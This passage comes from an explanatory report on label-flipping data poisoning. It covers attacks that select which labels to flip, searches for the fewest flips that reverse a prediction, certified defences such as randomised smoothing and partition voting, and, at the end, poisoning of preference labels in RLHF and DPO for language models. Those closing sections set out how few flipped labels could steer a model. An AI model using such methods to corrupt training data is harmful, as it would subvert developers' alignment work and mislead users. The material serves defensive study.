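The paper tests the method on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, using logistic regression and a small neural network, and averages the results over six runs. In each comparison, the random and chosen flips had the same limit on how many labels could be changed and the same level of access. The chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more, and the paper reports clear harm with 5% of the labels altered. It plots the accuracies as curves, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

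These results are not a lower bound on $D_r$ at the same percentage, because the definition of $D_r$ keeps the same wrong labels throughout training. The corrupt participant can flip different labels at each step, so an example may have a wrong label in one batch and the right one later. Many more than 5% of the examples may therefore have a wrong label at some point in training.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also varied how much of the data the attacker could reach. Suppose two attackers each flip 5% of all labels. One can reach half the examples and flips a tenth of them, and the other can reach only 5% and flips them all. The first attacker usually does more harm, because it can pick the worst flips from a larger pool. $D_r$ is defined for an attacker who can reach every label, so it overstates the harm a single annotator with a small share of the work could do.

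### The fewest labels that decide one prediction

The searches so far have targeted the model's overall error, which can hide the complete failure of a small class. In an experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, made a classifier mistake trucks for cars in 95.7% of cases, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so even a total failure on trucks could lower overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Ordinary variation between training runs probably also helps explain why accuracy did not fall at all.

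For targeted harm, it is often more useful to look for the smallest number of label flips that would reverse one prediction than for the greatest harm possible within a fixed budget of flips. In the nearest-neighbour example, this number is two. Yang and colleagues search for the smallest number of flips with an *influence function*, which estimates how changing some training examples would change a trained model, without retraining it.

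Let $\hat{w}$ be the trained weights, $N$ the number of training examples and $L$ the loss on one example. Let $H$ here be the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, which describes how steeply the objective rises as the weights move away from $\hat{w}$. If the examples in a set $S$ change their labels from $y_i$ to $y_i'$, retraining will move the weights by approximately

$$\Delta w \approx -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \big[\nabla_w L(x_i, y_i') - \nabla_w L(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

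Each relabelled example pushes on the weights, and $H^{-1}$ converts the total push into a movement. Multiplying $\Delta w$ by the slope of the prediction gives the estimated change in the predicted probability. For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, this simplifies. If the model gives the test input $x_t$ a probability $p_t$ of belonging to class 1, flipping the label of example $i$ changes that probability by about

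$$\pm \frac{1}{N}\, p_t(1-p_t)\; x_t^{\top} H^{-1} x_i$$

with a plus sign for a flip from 0 to 1. The last part measures how similar the training example is to the test input, from the model's point of view. Flips of similar examples therefore tend to have the largest effect, as in the nearest-neighbour rule.

The search ranks all the training examples by this estimate and adds up the effects, starting with the largest, until the total is enough to move the prediction across the threshold. Suppose a filter gives a message a 62% probability of being spam, and the most effective flips would lower it by 5, 4, 3 and 2 percentage points. The first three flips lower the estimated probability to exactly 50% and the fourth takes it below, so the search returns four labels. On a laptop processor, the search took less than a third of a second for each test input in every dataset.

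For logistic regression, adding up the effects gives only an approximation, because each flip changes the model on which the next estimate should be based. For a special kind of support vector machine, the effects add up exactly, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that a ranking of this sort finds the minimum. Yang and colleagues had to check their answers by relabelling the chosen examples and retraining. The table gives their results for models that use simple word counts or, for loans, the applicants' details.

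| Dataset | Training examples | Test cases for which the search found a set | Test cases for which retraining confirmed the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets, positive or negative | 18,000 | 100% | 75% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6,920 | 100% | 72% |
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 61% | 49% |
| Student essays, top grade or not | 11,678 | 77% | 40% |

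These results don't support the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can "always" flip a prediction. The search found no set for 39% of the loan cases, and about half of the sets it found for essays failed when the model was retrained. The body of the paper claims only that fewer than 2% of the labels are enough for many test points. In a sample of test cases, the average set had 67 labels for loans (0.3% of the training data) and 49 for hate speech (0.5%). For film reviews the average was 139 labels (2.0%), so some sets must have been larger than 2%.

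### Relabelling compared with removal

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) uses a similar ranking to choose examples to delete rather than relabel. In one case, the model wrongly classed a favourable film review as negative. Removing a single training example, a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed the prediction.

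After finding a set, the program can refine it by estimating the model without those examples, recalculating their influence and looking for a smaller set among them. On hate speech, this cut the average number of removals from 808 to 415. Several quite different sets may each be enough to reverse the same prediction, so a reviewer who checks one set and finds its labels correct has not shown that the prediction is sound.

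Changing a model's answer takes far fewer changes by relabelling examples than by removing them. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, relabelling needed an average of 67 examples for loans, 139 for film reviews and 49 for hate speech, while the better removal method needed 440, 637 and 412. Relabelling has more effect because it adds support for the other answer as well as removing support for the current one. In the influence estimate for logistic regression, the effect of removing an example equals the effect of flipping its label multiplied by $|y_i - p_i|$, where $y_i$ is the label and $p_i$ is the model's probability for that example. If the model already gives the right label a probability of 95%, this factor is 0.05, so a flip has an estimated 20 times the effect of a removal.

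A dataset can therefore look stable when a developer tests it by removing examples, yet still be fragile to wrong labels. The removal test is suited to checking whether a prediction depends on a few examples that may not belong in the dataset.

### What the number of flips can show an auditor

The most useful result for auditing comes from an experiment with random noise. Yang and colleagues relabelled a growing share of the training data and measured the model's accuracy and the average number of further label flips needed to reverse a prediction. Between 0% and 30% noise, accuracy barely changed, but the number of flips fell clearly, and it kept falling until half the labels were wrong.

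A simple majority vote shows how this can happen. Suppose a model classifies a charity's newsletters by the majority label among 100 similar training examples. If all the labels are right, it takes 51 flips to change the answer. If 30 are already wrong, the answer is still right, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem, but only 21 more flips are needed to change it. Past 50% noise, most labels are wrong, and more noise makes the wrong answer harder to change. This fits the experiment, in which the number of flips rose again between 50% and 90% noise.

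An auditor who tracks only accuracy would therefore see the problem late. The number of label flips needed to reverse a prediction also provides information beyond the model's confidence in it. The two are related, but Yang and colleagues found that a small number of flips could reverse some predictions that the hate-speech model made with high confidence.

The search can also trace a wrong answer to particular training labels. In one test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 hate-speech examples. The model then classed the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech, and the search traced this error to a single training text, "TRUTH NO LIE", wrongly labelled "hate". The paper says such texts closely resemble the test case, but these two share no words. A reviewer looking for similar sentences would probably have missed the connection.

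In another test, the researchers gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. They then ran the search on applicants the resulting model misclassified. For those with tag X, an average of 60% of the labels the search returned came from the corrupted group, compared with 23% for those with tag Y. Such a difference would give an auditor good reason to examine how one group got its labels.

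The search measures how much wrong labels could matter, but it doesn't reliably identify which labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues also flipped 30% of the labels at random and searched for the labels behind the resulting mistakes. For hate speech, about 87% of the labels found were ones they had flipped. For loans and film reviews, the figures were only about 34% and 38%, barely better than the 30% expected from picking labels at random.

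These methods also apply to a narrow range of models. The influence estimate relies on a convex loss, for which training has a single best answer. Some of the models in the study used text features from BERT, a neural network, but the researchers retrained only the logistic regression that used those features. The counts therefore can't simply be applied to a network in which every layer learns from the labels.

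### The objection that attackers know less

All these searches use information that an outsider would rarely have, such as the full training data, the learning algorithm and often the model's parameters. Paudice and colleagues call their own assumption of full knowledge unrealistic, and Shahid and colleagues call theirs "a bit unrealistic". Xiao and colleagues leave the case of an attacker with limited knowledge to future work. If real attackers could do only a small part of the reported damage, a company that planned its defences around these figures might misspend its money.

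An attack designed on one model may transfer to another, so an attacker could train a substitute model on similar data and use it to search for harmful labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that altered inputs which fool one model are likely to fool others, even when the models were trained on different datasets. It adds that attacks on training data also transfer, citing work by Muñoz-González and colleagues. This may be because the weakness comes from the data rather than from any one model.

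There is little direct evidence for label flips. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi derived their ranking for logistic regression and for a server that averages gradients. The ranking also did harm with a small neural network and with two other ways of combining gradients, the median and the trimmed mean, which are meant to limit the influence of a few bad participants. The corrupt gradients differed in size from honest ones by less than 3% on average, which made them hard to tell apart by size. The attacker could still read the model's parameters at every step, so these tests show that the ranking works beyond the case it was designed for, but they don't show that an attacker can do without that knowledge. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that a less informed attacker could use a substitute model, which they expect would be less effective, but they did not test this.

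Some people do have much of this knowledge. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi mention employees of data suppliers, attackers who have broken into labelling tools, and participants in joint training projects, who each receive a copy of the current model. The assumption is much more plausible for them than for an anonymous user who reports emails as spam.

A better answer to the objection is that a stress test should not depend on secrecy. Cryptographers similarly require a cipher to remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company can't be sure its data and methods will stay private, and it can't take back a leak. The developer who runs the test already has full access, so assuming that an attacker has it too requires no extra work. An attacker's knowledge is irrelevant to accidental errors. The objection is valid for the likelihood of the worst case but not for its size,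 so a worst-case figure shouldn't be used as a forecast.

Full knowledge also doesn't guarantee that a search will find the worst case. The ranking of Xiao and colleagues' searches changed from one dataset to another, so a developer who had run only one of them would sometimes have reported a model as more robust than it was. Running several searches and reporting the worst result is safer, but even if none of them finds harmful labels, that doesn't prove there are none.

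In the loan cases, for example, a set of labels that reverses the prediction exists for every applicant, including the 39% for whom the search found none. This is because flipping every training label in logistic regression with the usual penalty reverses the sign of all the weights and turns each probability $p$ into $1-p$, which changes every prediction when the threshold is 50%. One likely reason for the failures is the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 for an undecided prediction but only about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence. The estimate keeps using the small value even though each flip would have more effect as the model became less certain. The failed search doesn't show whether the smallest set for one of these applicants contains a dozen labels or several thousand.

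## Can a model be proven safe against a given number of wrong labels?

Some models can be proven safe against a given number of wrong labels, but researchers built most of these with the proof in mind. Some proofs rely on a vote among many classifiers. Others calculate the exact effect of each label, which is possible only in fairly simple or idealised models.

The usual measure of success is *certified accuracy*. At a budget of $r$ flips, it is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate shows that no $r$ flips would change the answer. Without the correctness requirement, a filter that answers "not spam" to every message would score 100%, because it ignores its training labels and no number of flips can affect it. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) includes such a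 constant classifier in its comparisons. With two equally common classes, this classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% at any budget.

*Median certified robustness* is the largest number of label flips at which at least half of the test inputs keep their certificates. Some papers count all test inputs and treat a wrong answer as a failure, while others count only the inputs that the model classifies correctly.

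Both measures let the attacker choose a different set of label flips for each test input, up to the full number allowed each time, so a single set used for all of them would probably do less harm than the measures indicate.

### Voting over noisy labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues use *randomised smoothing*, which others had developed to protect classifiers against small changes to their inputs. In principle, the developer flips each training label with a fixed probability $q$, trains a classifier on the altered data and records the class it predicts for the test input. After many repetitions, the most common class becomes the final prediction.

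The method works because random flips blur the difference between two sets of labels. If two labellings differ in only a few places, the noisy versions of one look much like the noisy versions of the other, so the two votes can't differ greatly. With two classes and a share $p$ of the vote for the winning answer, the prediction is safe against $r$ flips as long as

$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

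If the noise is 40% and the winner has 99% of the vote, this certifies 19 flips. With the same vote and 10% noise, it certifies none. But noise also makes the classifiers less accurate and splits the vote. At 40% noise, a winning share of 90% certifies only six flips. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, high noise left the classifiers barely better than guessing, and lower levels gave better certificates.

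Training many classifiers would be slow and couldn't establish the vote shares that the proof requires. With 12% noise, the formula certifies 175 flips only if the losing answer has a probability below about $10^{-230}$, which no sample of training runs could confirm. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate an upper limit on the losing answer's probability without sampling, using a standard inequality called the Chernoff bound. However, only this last, linear step learns from the labels, so its features have to come from somewhere else, such as a network trained without labels.

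One test used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Against an undefended model, a fairly crude attack could reverse the prediction for more than 99% of the test images by flipping 23 labels or fewer. The smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was still 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. The defence lowers accuracy on clean data. For telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, it reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%.

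### Splitting the labels among many voters

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training labels into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so flipping it can change at most one vote.

This holds only if flipping a label doesn't move the example into a different part. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images by pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assign them to the parts in turn. They also fix the order of the examples and the random seeds, so that a part with unchanged labels always produces the same classifier.

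Moving one vote from the winner to a rival reduces the winner's lead by two. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes and ties go to the class with the lower number, the certified radius is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ equals 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't.

Suppose 34 of 50 voters choose class 2, 12 choose class 1 and 4 choose class 3. Class 1 is the strongest rival and would win a tie, so its 12 votes count as 13. The formula gives (34 − 13)/2 = 10.5, which rounds down to 10. After ten votes have moved from class 2 to class 1, class 2 still leads by 24 to 22. An eleventh ties them at 23, and class 1 wins.

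The proof uses only the votes, so it works for any kind of classifier, including deep networks. However, the radius can't exceed $k/2$. Tolerating 500 flips therefore requires at least 1,000 voters, and on CIFAR-10 each would have only 50 labelled images to learn from. Levine and Feizi largely avoid this problem by first training a network to learn general features from all the images without their labels. Each voter then learns from its own labels how to use those features. The table shows some of their results, with the median taken over all test images.

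| Dataset | Voters | Median flips certified | Average accuracy of a single voter | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 485 | 80.8% | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 645 | 57.7% | 93.9% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 25 | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 176 | 83.6% | 95.8% |

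On CIFAR-10, going from 50 voters to 1,000 raises the median from 25 flips to 392 and lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. The individual voters become much less accurate, but the vote cancels out many of their mistakes.

A guarantee lowers accuracy far more if the attacker can also add or remove images. The unlabelled images can then no longer be trusted, so each voter has to learn everything from its own part of the data. The best median guarantee on CIFAR-10 covered nine insertions or deletions, and the vote was only 70% accurate. With 1,000 voters, the vote classified fewer than half of the images correctly (44.5%), so there was no median to report. Much of the strength of the label-flip certificates therefore comes from assuming that the images have not been tampered with.

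### Adding up the contributions of the labels

The voting proof assumes that a single flipped label could change any voter's answer. This is often too pessimistic, but improving on it requires knowing how the classifier depends on its training labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) introduced *LabelCert*, the first method to calculate this dependence exactly for neural networks.

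It relies on a theoretical result about very wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, training the network gives the same predictions as a kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. This kernel method measures similarity with the *neural tangent kernel*, which compares how the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. A proof about the kernel method therefore also applies to the infinitely wide network.

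LabelCert searches for the worst labels by integer programming, which is too slow for more than a few hundred labelled points.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a special case in which most of this work is unnecessary, and they call the resulting method *ScaLabelCert*. A support vector machine gives each training example a weight between 0 and a maximum, $C$. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the similarity between examples $i$ and $j$. If

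$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C}$$

then every example gets the maximum weight, whatever the labels are. With two classes and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the prediction for a test input $t$ is then simply the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\, Q_{ti}$$

This resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, except that every training example has a vote and the more similar ones count for more.

Suppose that seven labels contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −5 towards the predicted class, for a sum of 10. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the sum changes by twice that amount. Flipping the label that contributes 4 lowers the sum to 2, and also flipping one that contributes 3 lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction. No single flip can change the prediction, because the sum stays positive even when the label with the largest contribution is flipped. The certified radius is therefore exactly 1. Flipping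 the label that contributes −5 would only strengthen the prediction.

Because the contributions add up, the program only has to sort them once and count how many it must reverse. With more than two classes, it repeats the calculation for each of the classes other than the predicted one. A similar calculation works for kernel regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty, $\lambda$, that limits how closely it follows them.

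On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind kept what Mohgaonkar and colleagues call non-trivial certified accuracy with up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training data. Levine and Feizi's method, with 1,000 voters, couldn't certify any test image beyond 500 flips because of the $k/2$ limit.

### Fewer but sturdier voters

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combine exact calculation with voting, in a method called *EnsembleCert*. For each voter, it works out how many flips would change the vote to each other class. It then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the majority, which is a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly. In the example with 50 voters, suppose each vote takes three flips to change. An attacker has to move 11 votes, which takes 33 flips, so the certified radius rises from 10 to 32 although the model is the same.

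EnsembleCert can certify more flips with fewer voters, because it can take into account that the vote of a model trained on 5,000 labelled images is much harder to change than that of one trained on 50. With kernel regression on CIFAR-10, 10 voters gave a median of 219 certified flips and 1,000 voters gave 173. On MNIST, 12 voters gave 356 and 1,200 gave 82. Levine and Feizi's formula could never certify more than five flips with 10 voters, or six with 12.

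The advantage of having few voters depends on the penalty. The CIFAR-10 figures are for $\lambda = 100$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a few flipped labels could change the votes of even the voters with plenty of data, and the median grew almost in proportion to the number of voters.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' figures of 219 and 356 are not the highest published, either. Levine and Feizi report medians of 392 and 645, even though they count wrong answers as failures and Mohgaonkar and colleagues exclude them. The two papers use different classifiers, so the new figures are mainly evidence that the old formula gives a much weaker guarantee than a strong voter allows.

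In several of the new experiments, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same kind, each trained on part of the data, that voted on the answer. For the digits 1 and 7, the single model's certified accuracy was still close to 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ask whether splitting the data makes a model more or less robust. Even if it makes the model less robust, splitting has the advantage that its proof applies to ordinary networks.

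### What the exact certificates leave out

Keeping $C$ low enough for the shortcut may reduce accuracy somewhat. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the accuracy competitive but concede that their choice of $C$ may not be the best for clean data. The certificates also take time to compute, since each one covers a single prediction. On CIFAR-10, the average time per test image ranged from about 5 seconds with 50 voters to almost two minutes with 500.

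The bigger problem is that real networks have a finite width. If the narrowest layer has $w$ units, the network's output differs from that of the kernel method by an amount of order

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt{w}}$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. This expression falls slowly, from about 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to about 0.014 at a width of one million, and an unspecified constant multiplies it. In the example with seven labels, the worst single flip leaves a sum of 2. If the output of a real network could differ from the ideal by more than 2, the certificate for one flip would not be valid for that network. The proof is exact for an infinitely wide network and only approximate for any that a company could build.

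Infinite width also removes much of what makes deep learning useful, because the kernel stays fixed during training and the network doesn't learn new features from its labels the way ordinary networks do. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the proof covered only a network close to a linear classifier, with one hidden layer and no non-linear step. Its inputs were features that another network had already learned without labels.

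Another method applies to networks of finite width. It calculates upper and lower limits for every parameter at each training step, allowing for every possible set of flips. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, these limits soon become too wide to prove anything, sometimes after only a few steps. Their own method also clearly outperformed this one on CIFAR-10, although the two models compared were similar, not identical.

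### Graphs and corrupted inputs

Voting is hard to apply when labels are scarce, as they often are for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the simple splitting method on Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes. With 281 voters, each had about four labels on average, so most voters couldn't have seen an example of every class. Even with 80 voters, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% for an unsplit model.

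One solution is for each voter to generate extra labels from the few it has. It first spreads its labels along the links to neighbouring items. It then trains a model, adopts the most confident predictions as extra labels and trains again. Some of the extra labels will be wrong, which may make the voter less accurate. The certificate remains valid because each voter's extra labels come only from its own part of the data, so one flipped label still affects only one vote.

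The same approach covers attackers who add or remove links. It divides the links among the voters and fills the gaps with predicted links. A joint certificate covers any mixture of label flips and link changes up to a combined total. On several datasets, Gosch and colleagues report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods, with competitive accuracy.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers attackers who may change training labels, training inputs and the test input together. The threat model limits how many training examples the attacker can alter, how much each one's features and label can change, and how much the test input can change. The attacker can't add or delete examples. To build the smoothed model, the developer draws training sets at random from the full data, adds noise to their features and labels,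 and takes a vote of the models trained on them.

The proof depends on how much an attacker could shift the distribution of these random training sets. Suppose no noise is added and each training set consists of 100 examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from 50,000. If an attacker alters 100 of the 50,000, about 18% of the draws will contain at least one altered example. If one class originally wins 70% of the vote and the next has 20%, the first would still lead by about 52% to 38% even if every affected vote switched from the first class to the second. Altering 150 examples would affect about 26% of the draws, and the proof would fail.

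An *f-divergence* is a general measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Rose and Oprea use f-divergences to combine the effects of random draws and several kinds of noise without a new proof for each combination. This gives a range of safe limits on the number and size of alterations instead of a single radius, since a model that tolerates 50 slightly altered images may tolerate fewer heavily altered ones. For complex models, a developer usually has to estimate the vote shares from a sample of trained classifiers, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

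### How much tolerance is possible at all

Smaller random draws are less likely to contain a corrupted example. In the case above, a draw of ten photographs would hardly ever include a corrupted one, but ten are too few to learn from. The amount of clean data a task requires therefore seems to limit how much corruption any method can tolerate.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) generalise this in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence using a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ corrupted ones, up to a constant factor. If a task needs 500 clean examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100. The number $n$ depends on the input as well as the task. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so it should also be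 harder to attack.

Wang and colleagues prove the claim for some simple problems. In one, there are $m$ equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise each input's label. It needs on the order of $m$ examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. In a training set of size $N$, that input appears about $N/m$ times, and an attacker who corrupts those copies removes all the learner's evidence about its label. They also prove the claim for a problem in which the learner can already sort the inputs into the right groups and only has to learn each group's label.

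If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on splitting the data among voters by more than a constant factor, although such a factor can matter a great deal in practice. A developer can divide $N$ examples into $N/n$ parts, each just large enough to train an accurate voter, and the vote then tolerates up to about half as many corrupted examples as there are parts. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a refinement, *Finite Aggregation*, that gets larger certificates by using each example to train several voters.

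The conjecture also suggests that developers can improve tolerance by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing how the program made altered copies of the voters' training images, a step called augmentation. This doubled the vote's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

An earlier result by Levine and Feizi fits the same pattern. For the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version of their method classified 95.5% of the test images correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the training labels. This probably works because the two digits look so different that a program can separate them without labels. A few correct labels are then enough to identify which group is which.

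The conjecture remains unproven in general, and because its constant is unknown, a developer can't use it to calculate exactly how many corrupted examples a model can tolerate. It also assumes an attacker who can add and remove examples, so a model may tolerate more label flips than the conjecture suggests. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the damage from indiscriminate attacks, because the corrupted examples that spoil one prediction may not affect others.

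### Models without a useful certificate

None of these methods has produced a useful certificate for a deployed large language model, or for a large image or speech recognition system in which every layer learns from the labels. The largest training set in the experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, Levine and Feizi, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues is MNIST, which has 60,000 small images.

Each method is hard to apply to large models for a different reason. The exact form of label smoothing needs a linear classifier. Voting would work in principle, but to tolerate 100 flips a company would have to train at least 200 models, each on about half a percent of the labels, and run all of them for every query. The kernel methods describe infinitely wide networks, and kernel regression also has to compare every training example with every other, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues considered too demanding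 for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Language models add another difficulty because a certificate covers a choice from a fixed list of classes, while a written answer consists of hundreds of choices, each depending on the ones before.

Developers of smaller systems can get useful certificates if they plan for them. An email provider could use an existing network to turn each message into a list of features, as long as that network had never learned from the spam labels. It could then train a support vector machine with a low $C$ on those features and calculate an exact radius for every message. The guarantee would cover only wrong labels, so the provider would still have to trust the training messages and the network.

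## What can a few wrong labels do to a language model?

No useful certificate covers a large language model, so the evidence about the effect of wrong labels comes from calculations on simplified models and from experiments. The calculations give a minimum number of label flips needed to reach a chosen target, which generally grows with the dataset if the target stays fixed. Most of the experiments changed at least 5% of the labels, which means thousands in a large dataset. These experiments show that wrong labels can steer a language model, but they are much weaker evidence about what a handful of wrong labels could do.

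### How preference labels train a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it then learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Many developers add a stage that makes the model's answers more like those people prefer, using preference labels, which record which of two answers to a prompt an annotator chose. In this stage, a label flip means marking the worse answer as the better one.

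The established method for this stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts by training a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each answer a score, $r$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

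Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 points more than its rival wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If wrong labels cause the reward model to overrate long answers, the language model learns to write long answers.

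*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model. For any set of scores, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the earlier model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The formula also works backwards, so a language model's probabilities imply a score for every answer:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a constant}$$

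The new model gives the answer probability $\pi(y)$, and the earlier model gave it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the labels.

In both methods, the developer usually supplies the prompt and the two answers, and the annotator only chooses between them. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) therefore say that the most realistic attacker at this stage is arguably a malicious annotator who can change only the label. An annotator who is careless or misunderstands the instructions can corrupt the data in the same way.

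The harm is also limited because a flipped label can only reward one of two given answers, both already in the dataset. If none of the answers in the dataset recommends a particular product, for example, no set of flips can directly teach the model to recommend it.

### How many flips a target requires

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai derive a minimum number of flips for a simplified form of DPO. They assume a *log-linear* model, which represents each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called its features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. The features are scaled so that each answer's list, treated as a vector, has length at most 1.

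Let $z$ be the difference between the scores of the answer marked as better and the other answer. The loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$. If someone flips the label, the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(-z)$, and a little algebra shows that

$$-\log \sigma(-z) = -\log \sigma(z) + z$$

Flipping a label adds $z$ to the loss. In a log-linear model, $z$ is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, so its gradient doesn't depend on the weights. Each flip therefore shifts the loss gradient by the same vector throughout training, $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features. The shifts from several flips add up.

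Training ends where the gradient is zero. Suppose an attacker wants it to end at a particular set of weights, the target, and let $g$ be the gradient of the clean training loss at that point. The flips then have to produce a total shift of exactly $-g$. The features of two answers can differ by at most 2, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and the number of flips must satisfy

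$$r \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of $g$. If that length is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, each flip can cancel at most 0.2, so the attacker needs at least 100 flips. If the attacker is content to leave a gradient of length 2 at the target, the minimum falls to 90.

The figure of 100 depends on the size of the dataset, because $g$ is a sum over all the training pairs. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, so 100 flips are 1% of the labels. With 100,000 pairs of the same kind, the gradient at the same target would be about ten times as long, and the attacker would need at least 1,000 flips, again 1%. The percentage isn't exactly constant, because $g$ also includes a weight-penalty term that doesn't grow with the data.

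Lowering $\beta$ protects a model less than the formula seems to suggest. The paper points out that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker, but $\beta$ also multiplies the training pairs' contribution to $g$, so much of the apparent protection cancels out.

The minimum assumes that every flip pushes as hard as possible in exactly the right direction. A tighter condition allows for flips that push in different directions. Let $B$ be the length of the largest shift, and let $\mu$ measure how similar the directions of any two shifts can be, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel lines. No set of $K$ flips can reach the target if

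$$\lVert g \rVert^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

With the numbers above, $B = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.1$, this rules out every set of up to 311 flips. With $\mu = 1$, it rules out only sets of up to 99, as before. Since $\mu$ depends on the two most similar shifts in the dataset, a single near-duplicate comparison is enough to bring it close to 1. Large preference datasets probably contain many near-duplicates, so the tighter condition may seldom help.

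Chosen flips do more than random ones because they can all shift the model in the same direction. A hundred shifts of length 0.2 add up to 20 if they are aligned, but only to about 2 if their directions are unrelated. Natural errors can fall anywhere between these cases. If tired annotators tend to pick the longer answer, their mistakes all push the model towards longer answers, much as an attacker's flips would.

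Yang, Xu and Lai tested the method on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They took 50 pairs, flipped 7 labels chosen at random, and used the resulting model as the target. Their search recovered the same 7 labels. After retraining, the attacked model's answer probabilities were about 19 times as far from the clean model's as from the target model's. This confirms that the algebra works on real data. However, the target was reachable by design, and 7 labels out of 50 is 14%, so the test doesn't show that a few flips could redirect a model trained on a large dataset.

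### What the minimum leaves out

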